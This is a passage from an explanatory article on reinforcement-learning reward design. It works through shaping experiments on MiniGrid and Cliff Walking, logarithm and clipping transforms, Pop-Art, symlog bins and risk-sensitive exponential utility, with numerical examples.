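However, when the bonuses are positive, the deduction causes a large loss on the last step of every run, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where runs end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a second version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the final deduction close to zero on average.

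The table gives their DoorKey results. In each cell, the first number is how many million training steps the agent needed to learn the task, and the second is the average length of its runs afterwards.

| Reward | w = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | w = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | w = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 steps | Never learned | Never learned |
| Plain bonus | 1.46; 37.3 steps | 2.88; 60.5 steps | 6.07; 62.0 steps |
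| Bonus taken back at the end | 2.29; 37.1 steps | Never learned | Never learned |
| Bonus minus its average, taken back at the end | 1.67; 36.4 steps | 1.67; 51.8 steps | 1.26; 51.2 steps |

The adjusted version did best where the plain bonus most often changed the best policy. At the lowest weight, the plain bonus seldom changed the best policy and was fastest, though the agent without any bonus ended up with the shortest runs. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy setting the agent may learn that the bonuses are worthless before it solves the task. The unadjusted version has the same guarantee as the adjusted one, yet it failed in two of the three settings. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, so it's hard to tell how much the results would vary between independent training runs.

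Forbes and colleagues also used Cliff Walking, a task where an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal. A plain bonus for unfamiliar states and the unadjusted deduction each kept the agent from ever reaching the goal. With the adjusted deduction, the agent did as well as with no bonus. On a grid 50 squares long, it did better than with no bonus, but none of the agents learned a reliable route.

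### The same distances with and without a potential

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared a bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly by moving in a loop with a potential-based bonus built from the same distances. They published their conditions, measures and main tests before running any experiments. They then trained 160 agents, 10 with different random seeds for each combination of task, reward and field of view. All the agents learned with the same settings of PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

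Both tasks come from MiniGrid. The agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner, passing through the only opening in a line across the grid. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the run with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 minus a small deduction for the time taken, and a run stops after 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only an area of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds, because the shaping rewards cancel in every run, whatever the agent can see.

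The straight-line potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, so it began at −1 and rose towards zero as the agent neared the goal. The non-potential bonus rewarded the agent for every step that raised the potential without penalizing steps that lowered it, which is the mistake Randløv and Alstrøm had made.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated what a loop would earn. One step straight towards the goal pays 1/√72, or about 0.118. The agent has to turn before it can change direction, so going back and forth between two squares takes six actions: forward, two turns, forward, two turns. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever earns

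0.118 + 0.99⁶ × 0.118 + 0.99¹² × 0.118 + … = 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

For comparison, a 20-step run to the goal earns about 0.78 from the task after discounting, plus a little less than 1 in bonuses.

None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned either task. When they always took their most probable action, they looped in at least 99.7% of test runs. In runs that timed out, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses. The two-square loop would have given them at most 6.4 in 324 steps, so they must have found better loops. For example, going three squares forward and three back spreads the four turns over more steps that earn the bonus, and would give about 11.5.

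With the true potential, made from the same straight-line distances, all 10 agents learned the wall task with the larger view, and 7 out of 10 learned the lava task. The looping agents died least often in the lava, which ended only 7.7% of their early runs, so a designer who tracked only deaths would have picked the worst reward in the experiment.

### When the best policy survives but learning suffers

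Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a shortest-path potential, which measures the distance to the goal around the walls and lava. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so a higher score means faster or more reliable learning. The number in brackets is how many of 10 agents never learned.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
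|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task, though its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, agents soon learned to stay out of the lava, but many couldn't find the opening. In 88% of the runs that timed out with the larger view, the agent never crossed the line. The shortest path leads through the opening, while a straight line to the goal may lead into the lava.

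On the wall task, agents trained without shaping succeeded almost every time, so shaping could not improve the success rate much. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002).

Shaping also caused more runs to end in lava early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, lava ended 22.5% of runs without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the increase from the rule that the potential is zero wherever a run ends, but they had not planned statistical tests for these comparisons.

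Under that rule, stepping into lava takes the agent from a negative potential to zero, so the shaping reward for dying is positive. Halfway to the goal, the fatal step earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but dying gives it the remainder immediately. The best policy still avoids the lava, because only the goal brings any task reward, but an agent that has never found the goal hasn't yet learned of any reward it would lose by dying.

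Both potentials have this effect, so it can't explain why the straight-line one caused more deaths. A likely reason is that the straight-line potential also rewards the agent for approaching the lava where there is no opening.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried the obvious fix, lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to lava to discourage the agent from going near it. The agent learned no faster, and lava still ended 56.3% of early runs. The lower potential reduces the reward for approaching the lava but restores it when the agent steps in, so the fatal step gives 0.118 more reward than before. The reduction also applies next to the opening, which the agent has to use.

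The three failures on the wall task are harder to explain. These agents had the shortest-path potential and the smaller view, and they went in loops until time ran out, even though looping earns no discounted gain from a potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of negative potentials. An agent that stands still at the starting distance receives 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. That adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps, while the same effect adds a total of about 0.1 in a 20-step run to the goal.

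In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Discounting cancels this advantage over a whole run, but PPO learns from rewards over shorter stretches, and the training software also rescaled the rewards.

To test this explanation, they raised the potential by 1 everywhere except in final states, so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of 10 new agents still never learned. The other eight now got less shaping reward for timing out than for arriving, as intended, but they looped about as often as before. The small reward for waiting therefore can't be the whole cause.

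Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations, neither of which they tested. PPO relies on a second network to predict future reward, and when the agent sees only a small part of the grid, this network may be unable to predict shaping rewards that depend on the agent's position in the whole grid. Rescaling the rewards may also have interfered. The failures may be partly due to chance, since the average difference from unshaped agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

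### Shifting the potential

The raised potential in that test is an example of a method that Müller and Kudenko studied in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They worked out how large the shift should be for Q-learning. Suppose every estimate starts at the same number, Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if

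r + F + γQ₀ > Q₀

or equivalently r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀. For the shaping to guide exploration from the start, steps that raise the potential should pass this test and steps that lower it should fail. If r is the usual reward per step, the designer can arrange this, at least for large enough changes in potential, by adding b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to every shaped reward. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential does this everywhere except on the last step of a run.

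A test of the formula used a grid world with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, all other steps gave 0, and the initial estimates were −1, 0 or 1. For each initial estimate, the agents found the best route within 250,000 training steps only when the potential had the matching shift. All these potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so the failures came entirely from learning.

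When every step gave a reward of −1, some agents learned very quickly and others not at all, even with the right shift. With initial estimates of zero, the formula gives b = 1 and lowers the potential by 20. The potential of final states stays at zero, so shaping adds about 20 to the reward for the last step of any run, even if the time limit ended the run. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier run had timed out, which is the same effect that drew agents into the lava.

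The formula also worked roughly as expected with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, agents learned reliably with b at 0 or 1, and best at 1. In Cart Pole, where each step of keeping a pole upright gives a reward of 1, shifts of zero or below helped, but agents scored near zero with positive shifts.

Even a well-chosen potential can give a negative reward for small steps in the right direction. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.05 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. The smallest improvement that earns a positive reward grows with the potential, so under a positive potential the problem gets worse as the agent approaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially. If the original potential is x and the designer uses 32ˣ instead,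 any step that raises x by more than about 0.003 earns a positive shaping reward, wherever the agent is.

### Using the learner's own estimates

A designer without a map or a distance measure can build the potential from what the agent has learned so far. Adamczyk and colleagues did this in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, setting the potential to a constant k times the agent's current estimate of V*. For small enough k, they proved that a learner with a table of values settles on

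Q*(s, a) − (k/(1 + k)) V*(s)

which leaves the best action in every state unchanged.

Adamczyk and colleagues tried the method on 40 Atari games with a neural network. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, and more than doubled in 5 of those, but fell in 6. These figures somewhat overstate the gains to expect when k has to be chosen in advance, because the researchers ran six nonzero values of k on each game and reported the one with the best average score over five runs.

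The proof doesn't cover the settings that worked best. It requires k to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at the γ of 0.99 used for Atari. The best single k across the games was about 2, some 400 times larger. In a small grid world with a table of values, performance also kept improving beyond the proven limit, and at roughly three times the limit the learner needed about 20% fewer steps to settle. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between a shaping reward's rate of change and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem.

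## What do logarithms, clipping and other curves do to the best policy?

A curve that always rises, such as a logarithm or a square root, preserves the ranking of individual rewards. It therefore can't change the best policy if an agent makes one choice, receives one reward and the outcome isn't random. It can change the best policy when the learner adds or averages the transformed rewards, and nearly every learner does both.

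### Curves and chance

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 40 and a gamble that gives 100 or 1 with equal probability. The gamble gives 50.5 on average, so an agent that maximises the expected return takes it. If the designer replaces each reward with its natural logarithm, the sure reward becomes 3.69, while the gamble gives 4.61 or 0, an average of 2.30, so the agent takes the sure reward instead. Going from 1 to 10 adds as much to the logarithm as going from 10 to 100, so the gamble is now equivalent to a sure reward of 10.

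The logarithm is concave, which means that it gets flatter as the reward grows. For any concave function f, Jensen's inequality says that

E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X])

In the example, the left side is 2.30 and the right side is log 50.5, or 3.92. For a convex function, which gets steeper, the inequality is reversed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this by squaring a number that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The square of the average is 1, and the average of the squares is 2. For a straight line the two sides are equal, which is why scaling and shifting don't affect choices between gambles when the objective is the mean.

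A concave curve therefore makes an agent risk-averse, and a convex curve makes it risk-seeking. For example, squaring the rewards would make the gamble on 100 or 1 better than a sure 60, because the gamble's squared reward averages 5,000.5 and the square of 60 is 3,600.

Some curves are concave in one range and convex in another. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, discuss prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, so people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. One common way to take logarithms of negative rewards has the same shape, since it turns a loss of r into −log(1 + r). A sure loss of 40 becomes −3.71, while an even chance of losing 100 or 1 becomes −2.65 on average. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although it loses 50.5 on average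 instead of 40. A designer who chose the logarithm to make the agent cautious would make it seek risk wherever rewards are negative.

*Follow the Winners* (2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing curve to the return has no effect on a learner whose updates depend only on how returns rank against each other. Taking logarithms, for example, still leaves a return of 100 ranked above 40, and 40 above 1. These learners also have a risk preference, but it comes from the ranking rule.

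### Each reward or the whole return

Where the designer applies the logarithm matters even when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose plan X gives rewards of 10 and then 1, plan Y gives rewards of 4 and then 4, and there is no discounting.

| Score | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 11 | 8 | X |
| Logarithm of the total | 2.40 | 2.08 | X |
| Sum of the logarithms | 2.30 | 2.77 | Y |

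Y wins in the last row because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and Y's rewards have the larger product, 16 against 10. For a given total, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so taking the logarithm of each reward favors plans that spread reward evenly over time. Caution can't explain the result, because neither plan involves any risk.

Taking the logarithm of each reward separately can also fail to penalise the risk that the designer wanted to avoid. Suppose each of two steps gives a reward of 100 or 1. Under one policy, a single coin toss decides both rewards, so the total is 200 or 2. Under another, a coin toss decides the first reward and the second is always the other amount, so the total is always 101. The expected sum of the logarithms is 4.61 for both policies, because each reward is equally likely to be 100 or 1. The expected logarithm of the total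 is 3.00 for the first policy and 4.62 for the second. A designer who is worried about bad runs rather than individual bad steps needs to transform the total, which is harder to optimise.

Applying a curve to each reward also makes the score depend on how the environment divides the points. With f(r) = log(1 + r), four rewards of 1 are worth 4 × 0.69 = 2.77, while a single reward of 8 is worth 2.20, so the agent prefers the four small rewards even though they total half as many points. If the environment gave the same 8 points as eight rewards of 1, they would be worth 5.55. Under any concave curve that starts at zero, splitting a reward into smaller ones increases its total value or leaves it unchanged. Two versions of a game that differ only in whether they award points per coin or per bag of coins can therefore have different best policies.

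### Zero, negative rewards and the offset

The plain logarithm also makes rewards between 0 and 1 negative, so collecting one lowers the sum. For example, a reward of 0.5 becomes −0.69. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and negative rewards have no real logarithm. Designers usually use log(r + c) instead, where c is a constant.

As with the returns of 1 or 9 earlier, adding a constant can reverse the choice. With c = 1,000, the sure 40 scores log 1,040 = 6.947, and the gamble scores the average of log 1,100 and log 1,001, which is 6.956, so the gamble wins again. It wins for any c above about 71. Between 1,000 and 1,100 the logarithm is almost a straight line, so the agent maximises something close to the plain average. A designer might add a large offset just to avoid taking the logarithm of a negative number, and remove most of the agent's caution without noticing.

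When the designer transforms each reward r to log(r + c), the offset c also matters on steps with zero reward, because each one now contributes log c. In a task that can end early, this favours long runs if c = 1,000 (log c = 6.91) and short runs if c = 0.01 (log c = −4.61). Subtracting log c from every transformed reward removes this effect and leaves log(1 + r/c).

In that form, c acts as the unit of reward, and the choice of unit can still change which policy is best. With c = 1, four rewards of 1 beat one reward of 8, as before. With c = 100, the single reward wins by 0.077 to 0.040. Rewriting a game's scores in hundreds of points could therefore change the best policy, even though it only divides every reward by 100.

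Researchers still use per-reward logarithms for exploration bonuses. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) rewards the agent with the logarithm of a measure of how unfamiliar a state is. In tasks where the agent should stay close to familiar states, the paper uses the same quantity as a penalty. The logarithm applies only to this bonus or penalty, not to the task's own reward.

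### Clipping in Atari games

Early work in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies or values, adopted a cruder curve called clipping. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play many Atari 2600 games with the same settings. Because scores differ widely in scale between games, DQN clips rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1.

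Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes nothing in Pong, where rewards never leave that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts for no more than eating a pellet. Most nonzero rewards in Atari games are larger than 1 in size, so an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how much, and one reward of 100 counts for less than three rewards of 1.

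Unlike a logarithm, clipping can make different rewards equal, so it can affect even a single choice with no randomness. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. If the reward is the number of pins knocked down and the designer clips it, every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations in a game, but an agent trained on clipped rewards can't distinguish them by reward.

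In the door problem from earlier, clipping changes the best choice from waiting to taking the door. The final reward of 10 and the door's reward of 4 both become 1, so waiting is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and the door is worth 1.

Clipping can also undo the guarantee for potential-based shaping if the designer clips after adding the shaping reward. In the bicycle example with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earned 2 and a move back earned −4, so a loop had a total reward of −2. Clipping changes these rewards to 1 and −1, which brings the loop's total to 0.

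Even so, agents trained on clipped rewards played many games well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this partly to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit collecting many rewards regardless of their size. There is little reason to expect the same strategy to suit a warehouse or a power grid.

### Rescaling instead of clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted the numerical benefits of clipping without changing the objective. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learner's targets, the numbers that its value estimates should move towards. The network learns the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the original target. The program converts a prediction back to the original units by multiplying it by σ and adding μ.

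Changing μ or σ would normally alter every prediction the network has already learned. Suppose the network outputs 5 while μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the prediction is 5. If large rewards then move μ to 20 and σ to 10, the same output means 10 × 5 + 20 = 70. Pop-Art prevents this by rewriting the network's last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes −1.5 and the prediction is still 10 × (−1.5) + 20 = 5. Because the program reverses the rescaling exactly, the objective is still the expected return under the unclipped rewards.

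Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. They first measured the size of the gradients, which determine how far each update moves the network. With raw rewards, the typical size varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude, so any single step size would be far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders, and Pop-Art to less than two.

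Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score, relative to human play, was only 0.4 percentage points in Pop-Art's favour, but scores on individual games differed a great deal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher, while the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike. The clipped version also limited the size of prediction errors, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of clipping the rewards.

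In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher. The agent with Pop-Art quickly shot the mothership, which brings many points and leads to the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to discounting. At γ = 0.99, both agents gave weight only to rewards within a dozen or so seconds, and the clipped agent's steadier play happened to earn more points over a whole game. Restoring the true rewards doesn't guarantee a higher score when another part of the objective, here the discount factor, also differs from how the game is scored.

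Later work placed more emphasis on Pop-Art's ability to handle many scales at once. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games together. Its median score was 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without it. The same kind of agent without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it.

### Curves on value estimates

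Pohlen and colleagues took another route. They left the rewards alone and applied a curve to the learner's value estimates:

f(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x

This value-estimate transform, introduced earlier, is roughly a square root, with a small linear term that keeps the inverse well behaved. It turns 10 into 2.42 and 1,000 into 40.6, so the network has to learn a much narrower range of numbers. In each update, the program converts the stored estimate back to ordinary units, discounts it, adds the reward, and applies the curve again. Because the program never adds rewards on the curved scale, the splitting problem doesn't arise.

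In a deterministic environment, this leaves the best policy unchanged. In the door problem, the three waiting states have true values of 8.1, 9 and 10. The learner stores f(10) = 2.42 for the last one. For the state before it, the learner converts 2.42 back to 10, discounts it to 9 and stores f(9) = 2.25. At the start, it stores f(8.1) = 2.10 for waiting and f(4) = 1.28 for the door. Every stored number is f of the true value and f is increasing, so the learner ranks the actions correctly.

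This argument fails when outcomes are random, because the learner applies the curve to each possible outcome before averaging. For the gamble on 100 or 1, the targets are f(100) = 10.05 and f(1) = 0.42, which average 5.24. The sure 40 has a target of 5.80. The curve was meant only to stabilise learning, but it makes the agent risk-averse. The agent picks the sure 40 because it values the gamble at 33.8 instead of its average of 50.5.

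Pohlen and colleagues acknowledged that in random environments the learner may settle on something other than f of the true values. They proved that it settles, but only for small discount factors. With their curve, the proof requires γ below 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02, but they trained with γ = 0.999.

This caution also differs from the caution that a logarithm or square root of the total produces. A value estimate covers only future rewards, so what the agent has already collected doesn't affect how it treats the next gamble. Under the logarithm of the total, an agent that has collected nothing would take the sure 40, but one that has already collected 1,000 would take the gamble on 100 or 1, because the calculation is the same as the one with the offset of 1,000.

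In practice the method worked well on Atari. The larger version of Pohlen and colleagues' full system, which also used human demonstrations and an extra term to stabilise learning, beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. When they tested the parts separately on six games, scores fell substantially if they removed the curve or replaced it with Pop-Art. They suspected that Pop-Art did worse because the demonstrations contained large rewards from the start, before its running estimates had adapted. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), curves on value estimates then became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, including in Agent57, a leading system of the time.

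Atari is a favourable test for such a curve. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap* notes that the console is deterministic by design. Researchers often add a random number of idle steps at the start of a game, but these come before the agent's first choice and don't make the outcomes of later choices random.

Even in a deterministic environment, a curve can affect what a network of limited size learns. *Return-based Scaling* observes that these curves shrink large errors and leave small ones nearly unchanged, which changes what learning emphasizes. Under Pohlen and colleagues' curve, mistaking a value of 1,000 for 1,010 produces an error of about 0.26, while mistaking 0 for 10 produces an error of 2.42. If the network can't fit every value accurately, it will fit the small ones more closely.

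### Taking the average before the logarithm

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a logarithmic scale for a different reason. With a low discount factor, the difference in value between the best action and the next best shrinks rapidly with distance from the reward. Suppose one action moves the agent a step closer to a reward of 1 and the other a step further away, with γ = 0.9. If the better action collects the reward immediately, the difference is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the reward is 50 steps further off, it is about 0.001, which a small error in the network can reverse. The difference between the logarithms of the two values is 0.21 in both cases.

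Their curve is log(x + γᵏ), apart from constants that scale and shift it. The offset γᵏ is the value of a reward of 1 k steps ahead, and it sets roughly the smallest value the learner can represent accurately.

The logarithmic curve alone has the same fault as the square root, which van Seijen and colleagues attribute to Jensen's inequality. Their correction splits each update into two steps. The first converts the stored estimate to ordinary units and moves the converted value a fraction η₁ of the way towards the new target. The second takes the logarithm of the result and moves the stored estimate a fraction η₂ of the way towards it.

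When η₁ is small, the first step does most of the averaging over chance in ordinary units, and the logarithm acts only on small changes, over which it is nearly linear. For the gamble on 100 or 1, ignoring the offset and taking η₂ to be very small, the learner's estimate settles at 10 if η₁ is 1, about 48 if η₁ is 0.1, and 50.3 if η₁ is 0.01. At 0.1, the learner already correctly values the gamble above the sure 40.

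Van Seijen and colleagues proved that a learner with a table of values reaches the optimal values, even in random environments, if η₁ shrinks to zero and the two step sizes together meet the usual conditions for Q-learning. In their Atari experiments they held η₁ at 0.1, so some underestimation would remain wherever outcomes were random.

To handle negative rewards, the learner keeps one estimate for positive rewards and another for the size of negative ones, converts both to ordinary units, and subtracts the second from the first. A simpler offset, adding 1 inside the logarithm, was rejected because it moved the values to a range where the curve is too straight to even out the differences between actions.

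Van Seijen and colleagues compared this version of DQN with the original on 55 Atari games in which the environment repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, so there was randomness during play as well as at the start. After tuning on six games, the modified version worked best at γ = 0.96, while ordinary DQN worked best at 0.99. They doubted that the lower discount factor alone explained the modified version's strong results.

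DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented, solves the problem of averages more directly. The system learns a model of its environment, practises inside that model, and used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Its curve is

symlog(x) = sign(x) log(|x| + 1)

which is close to x near zero and works for negative numbers. The inverse is called symexp.

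The simplest way to use symlog is to train a network to predict symlog(x) with squared error and apply symexp to its output. This works when the target is certain, but for the gamble on 100 or 1, the network would learn the average of the two symlogs, 2.65, which symexp turns into 13.2.

For rewards and returns, which may be random, Hafner and colleagues therefore use symlog only to place a series of reference values, or bins. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at large values. If neighbouring bins are one unit apart on the symlog scale, for example, two of them lie at 53.6 and 147.4. For a target of 100, the program gives 50.5% of the weight to the lower bin and 49.5% to the upper one, so that their weighted average is 100. The network learns probabilities for the bins, and its prediction is their weighted average in ordinary units. After many gambles with equal chances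 of 100 and 1, it predicts 50.5.

The size of the gradient depends on the probabilities, not on the bins' values, so a reward of a million doesn't cause an enormous update. The learner gets the numerical advantage of a logarithm but still estimates the ordinary mean.

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) adapted the method to PPO, but its version loses that property when it runs without bins. It then trains the value network with a squared error on the symlog scale, so its predictions of random positive returns will tend to be too low. PPO uses those predictions to calculate whether an action did better than expected, and often to estimate rewards it hasn't yet observed, so the error can affect the policy.

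### Running statistics

Many systems use no curve at all and divide by a running measure of spread. *K-Score* (2026) gives the usual formula for returns:

(G − μ)/(σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If μ and σ were fixed, shifting and scaling the return this way would not change the best policy, but doing the same to each reward could still change how long a run should last.

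The estimates change as the agent's behaviour changes. *K-Score* points out that they depend on arbitrary choices, such as how quickly old data lose weight, and become unreliable when the distribution of rewards shifts. After an agent improves tenfold, a reward that used to count as 10 may count as 1.

A changing divisor can also stop the rewards added by potential-based shaping from cancelling out. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that call shaping guarantees into question. If the divisor doubles between an agent's arrival in a state and its departure, the agent loses only half of the shaping reward it gained. Lowering the state's potential in between has a similar effect. Applying the same divisor to every reward in a batch avoids the problem.

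Hafner and colleagues also objected that when rewards are rare, their standard deviation is close to zero, so dividing by it can greatly magnify noise. DreamerV3 instead divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that range exceeds 1. It also gives the agent a bonus for random actions, so the scale of the returns affects how much the agent explores.

Two experiments from 2026 show that normalising rewards can greatly help or harm learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by 1,000, which doesn't change which policy maximises the expected return. The score of A2C, a standard algorithm, fell from 0.993 to 0.002, while A2C with Pop-Art normalisation scored 0.996. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 instead left both versions near the level of random play. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026),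 normalising rewards throughout training significantly lowered the agents' learned estimates of empowerment in Craftax-Classic, a survival game, but phasing normalisation in or out on a schedule avoided the problem. Normalisation made no significant difference in tasks with continuous movement.

### What recent systems use

Some Atari research still clips rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1 for training but reports the raw game scores. Such results measure how well an agent does on an objective it wasn't trained to maximise.

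Bins spaced by symexp are also used outside DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as a representative system of its kind. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) use such bins to predict rewards in MR.Q, an algorithm they ran on 118 environments with the same settings. MR.Q also divides its value targets by the average size of the rewards in its stored data. Replacing the bins with a squared error lowered the average Atari score by 0.79, on a scale where 1 is the gap between random and human play, but had no clear effect on the simulated walking tasks in the Gym benchmark. Removing the division made no clear difference on any of the four benchmarks.

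Other recent systems scale each task's rewards separately. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) divide them by the largest return the agent has achieved in that task so far. They explain that when one network learns many tasks, those with larger rewards produce larger errors and stronger gradients, so differences in scale implicitly prioritize some tasks over others. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the best policy for any task on its own, but if the network can't do well at every task, the divisors affect which ones it does badly.

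*ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn Atari games one after another, addressed the same problem with a fixed multiplier for each game, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. Its researchers also considered Pop-Art and symlog, but chose fixed multipliers partly because they kept the comparison easy to interpret. They had also tried an automatic, nonlinear rescaling of the learning signal, which made agents worse at single games.

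## When should an objective be risk-sensitive?

The square-root curve on value estimates can make an agent cautious by accident. Designers who want caution need an objective that depends on the spread of returns as well as their mean.

Maximizing the expected return is a good objective when returns add up over many independent runs and only the total matters. If a warehouse runs the same policy 10,000 times a year and can tolerate a bad day, its yearly total will probably be close to 10,000 times the expected return. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should pick the bet with the highest expected value every week.

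### When the mean misleads

An average over many agents can fail to show that each agent is likely to be ruined over time. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Russian roulette. If six people play one round each, one dies on average, but a person who plays ten rounds has a (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, chance of surviving.

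They also imagine a self-driving car that finishes half its journeys very fast and crashes in the other half. If a fast journey is worth 300, a crash 0 and a careful journey 100, the reckless policy has a mean of 150 and the careful policy a mean of 100. Here the designer could lower the reward for a crash to −1,000, which reduces the reckless policy's mean to −350. It makes sense to check whether the rewards are wrong before changing the objective.

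Rare disasters barely affect the mean. Suppose a policy has a return of 12 in almost every run but loses 10,000 in one run out of 10,000. Its mean return is about 11, which is higher than that of a policy that always returns 10. Someone who couldn't survive a loss of 10,000 may prefer the policy that always returns 10. But a risk-sensitive objective won't help if the disaster never happens in training. There is a 90% chance that it won't happen in 1,000 training runs, and the policy will then appear to always return 12.

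The mean also depends on probabilities that the designer may have wrong, for instance because they come from a rough simulator. When gains compound, a few extremely lucky runs can account for nearly all of the mean.

### Exponential utility

The most common risk-sensitive objective is exponential utility, mentioned earlier. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, credit it to Howard and Matheson's work of 1972. It ranks policies by

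(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

The exponential is a total transform. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β converts the average back to units of reward, so the result is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that has the same value under the objective as the gamble. A negative β makes the agent cautious, as before, and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the mean return.

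In the earlier choice between a sure 40 and even odds of 100 or 1, at β = −0.1, exp(βG) is almost zero for the return of 100 and 0.905 for the return of 1. The average is 0.452, its logarithm is −0.793, and dividing by −0.1 gives the gamble a value of 7.9.

| β | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.1 | Gamble |
| 0 (plain mean) | 50.5 | Gamble |
| −0.001 | 49.3 | Gamble |
| −0.01 | 38.7 | Sure 40 |
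| −0.1 | 7.9 | Sure 40 |

The choice flips near β = −0.009. As β becomes more negative, the value of the gamble falls towards 1, its worst outcome.

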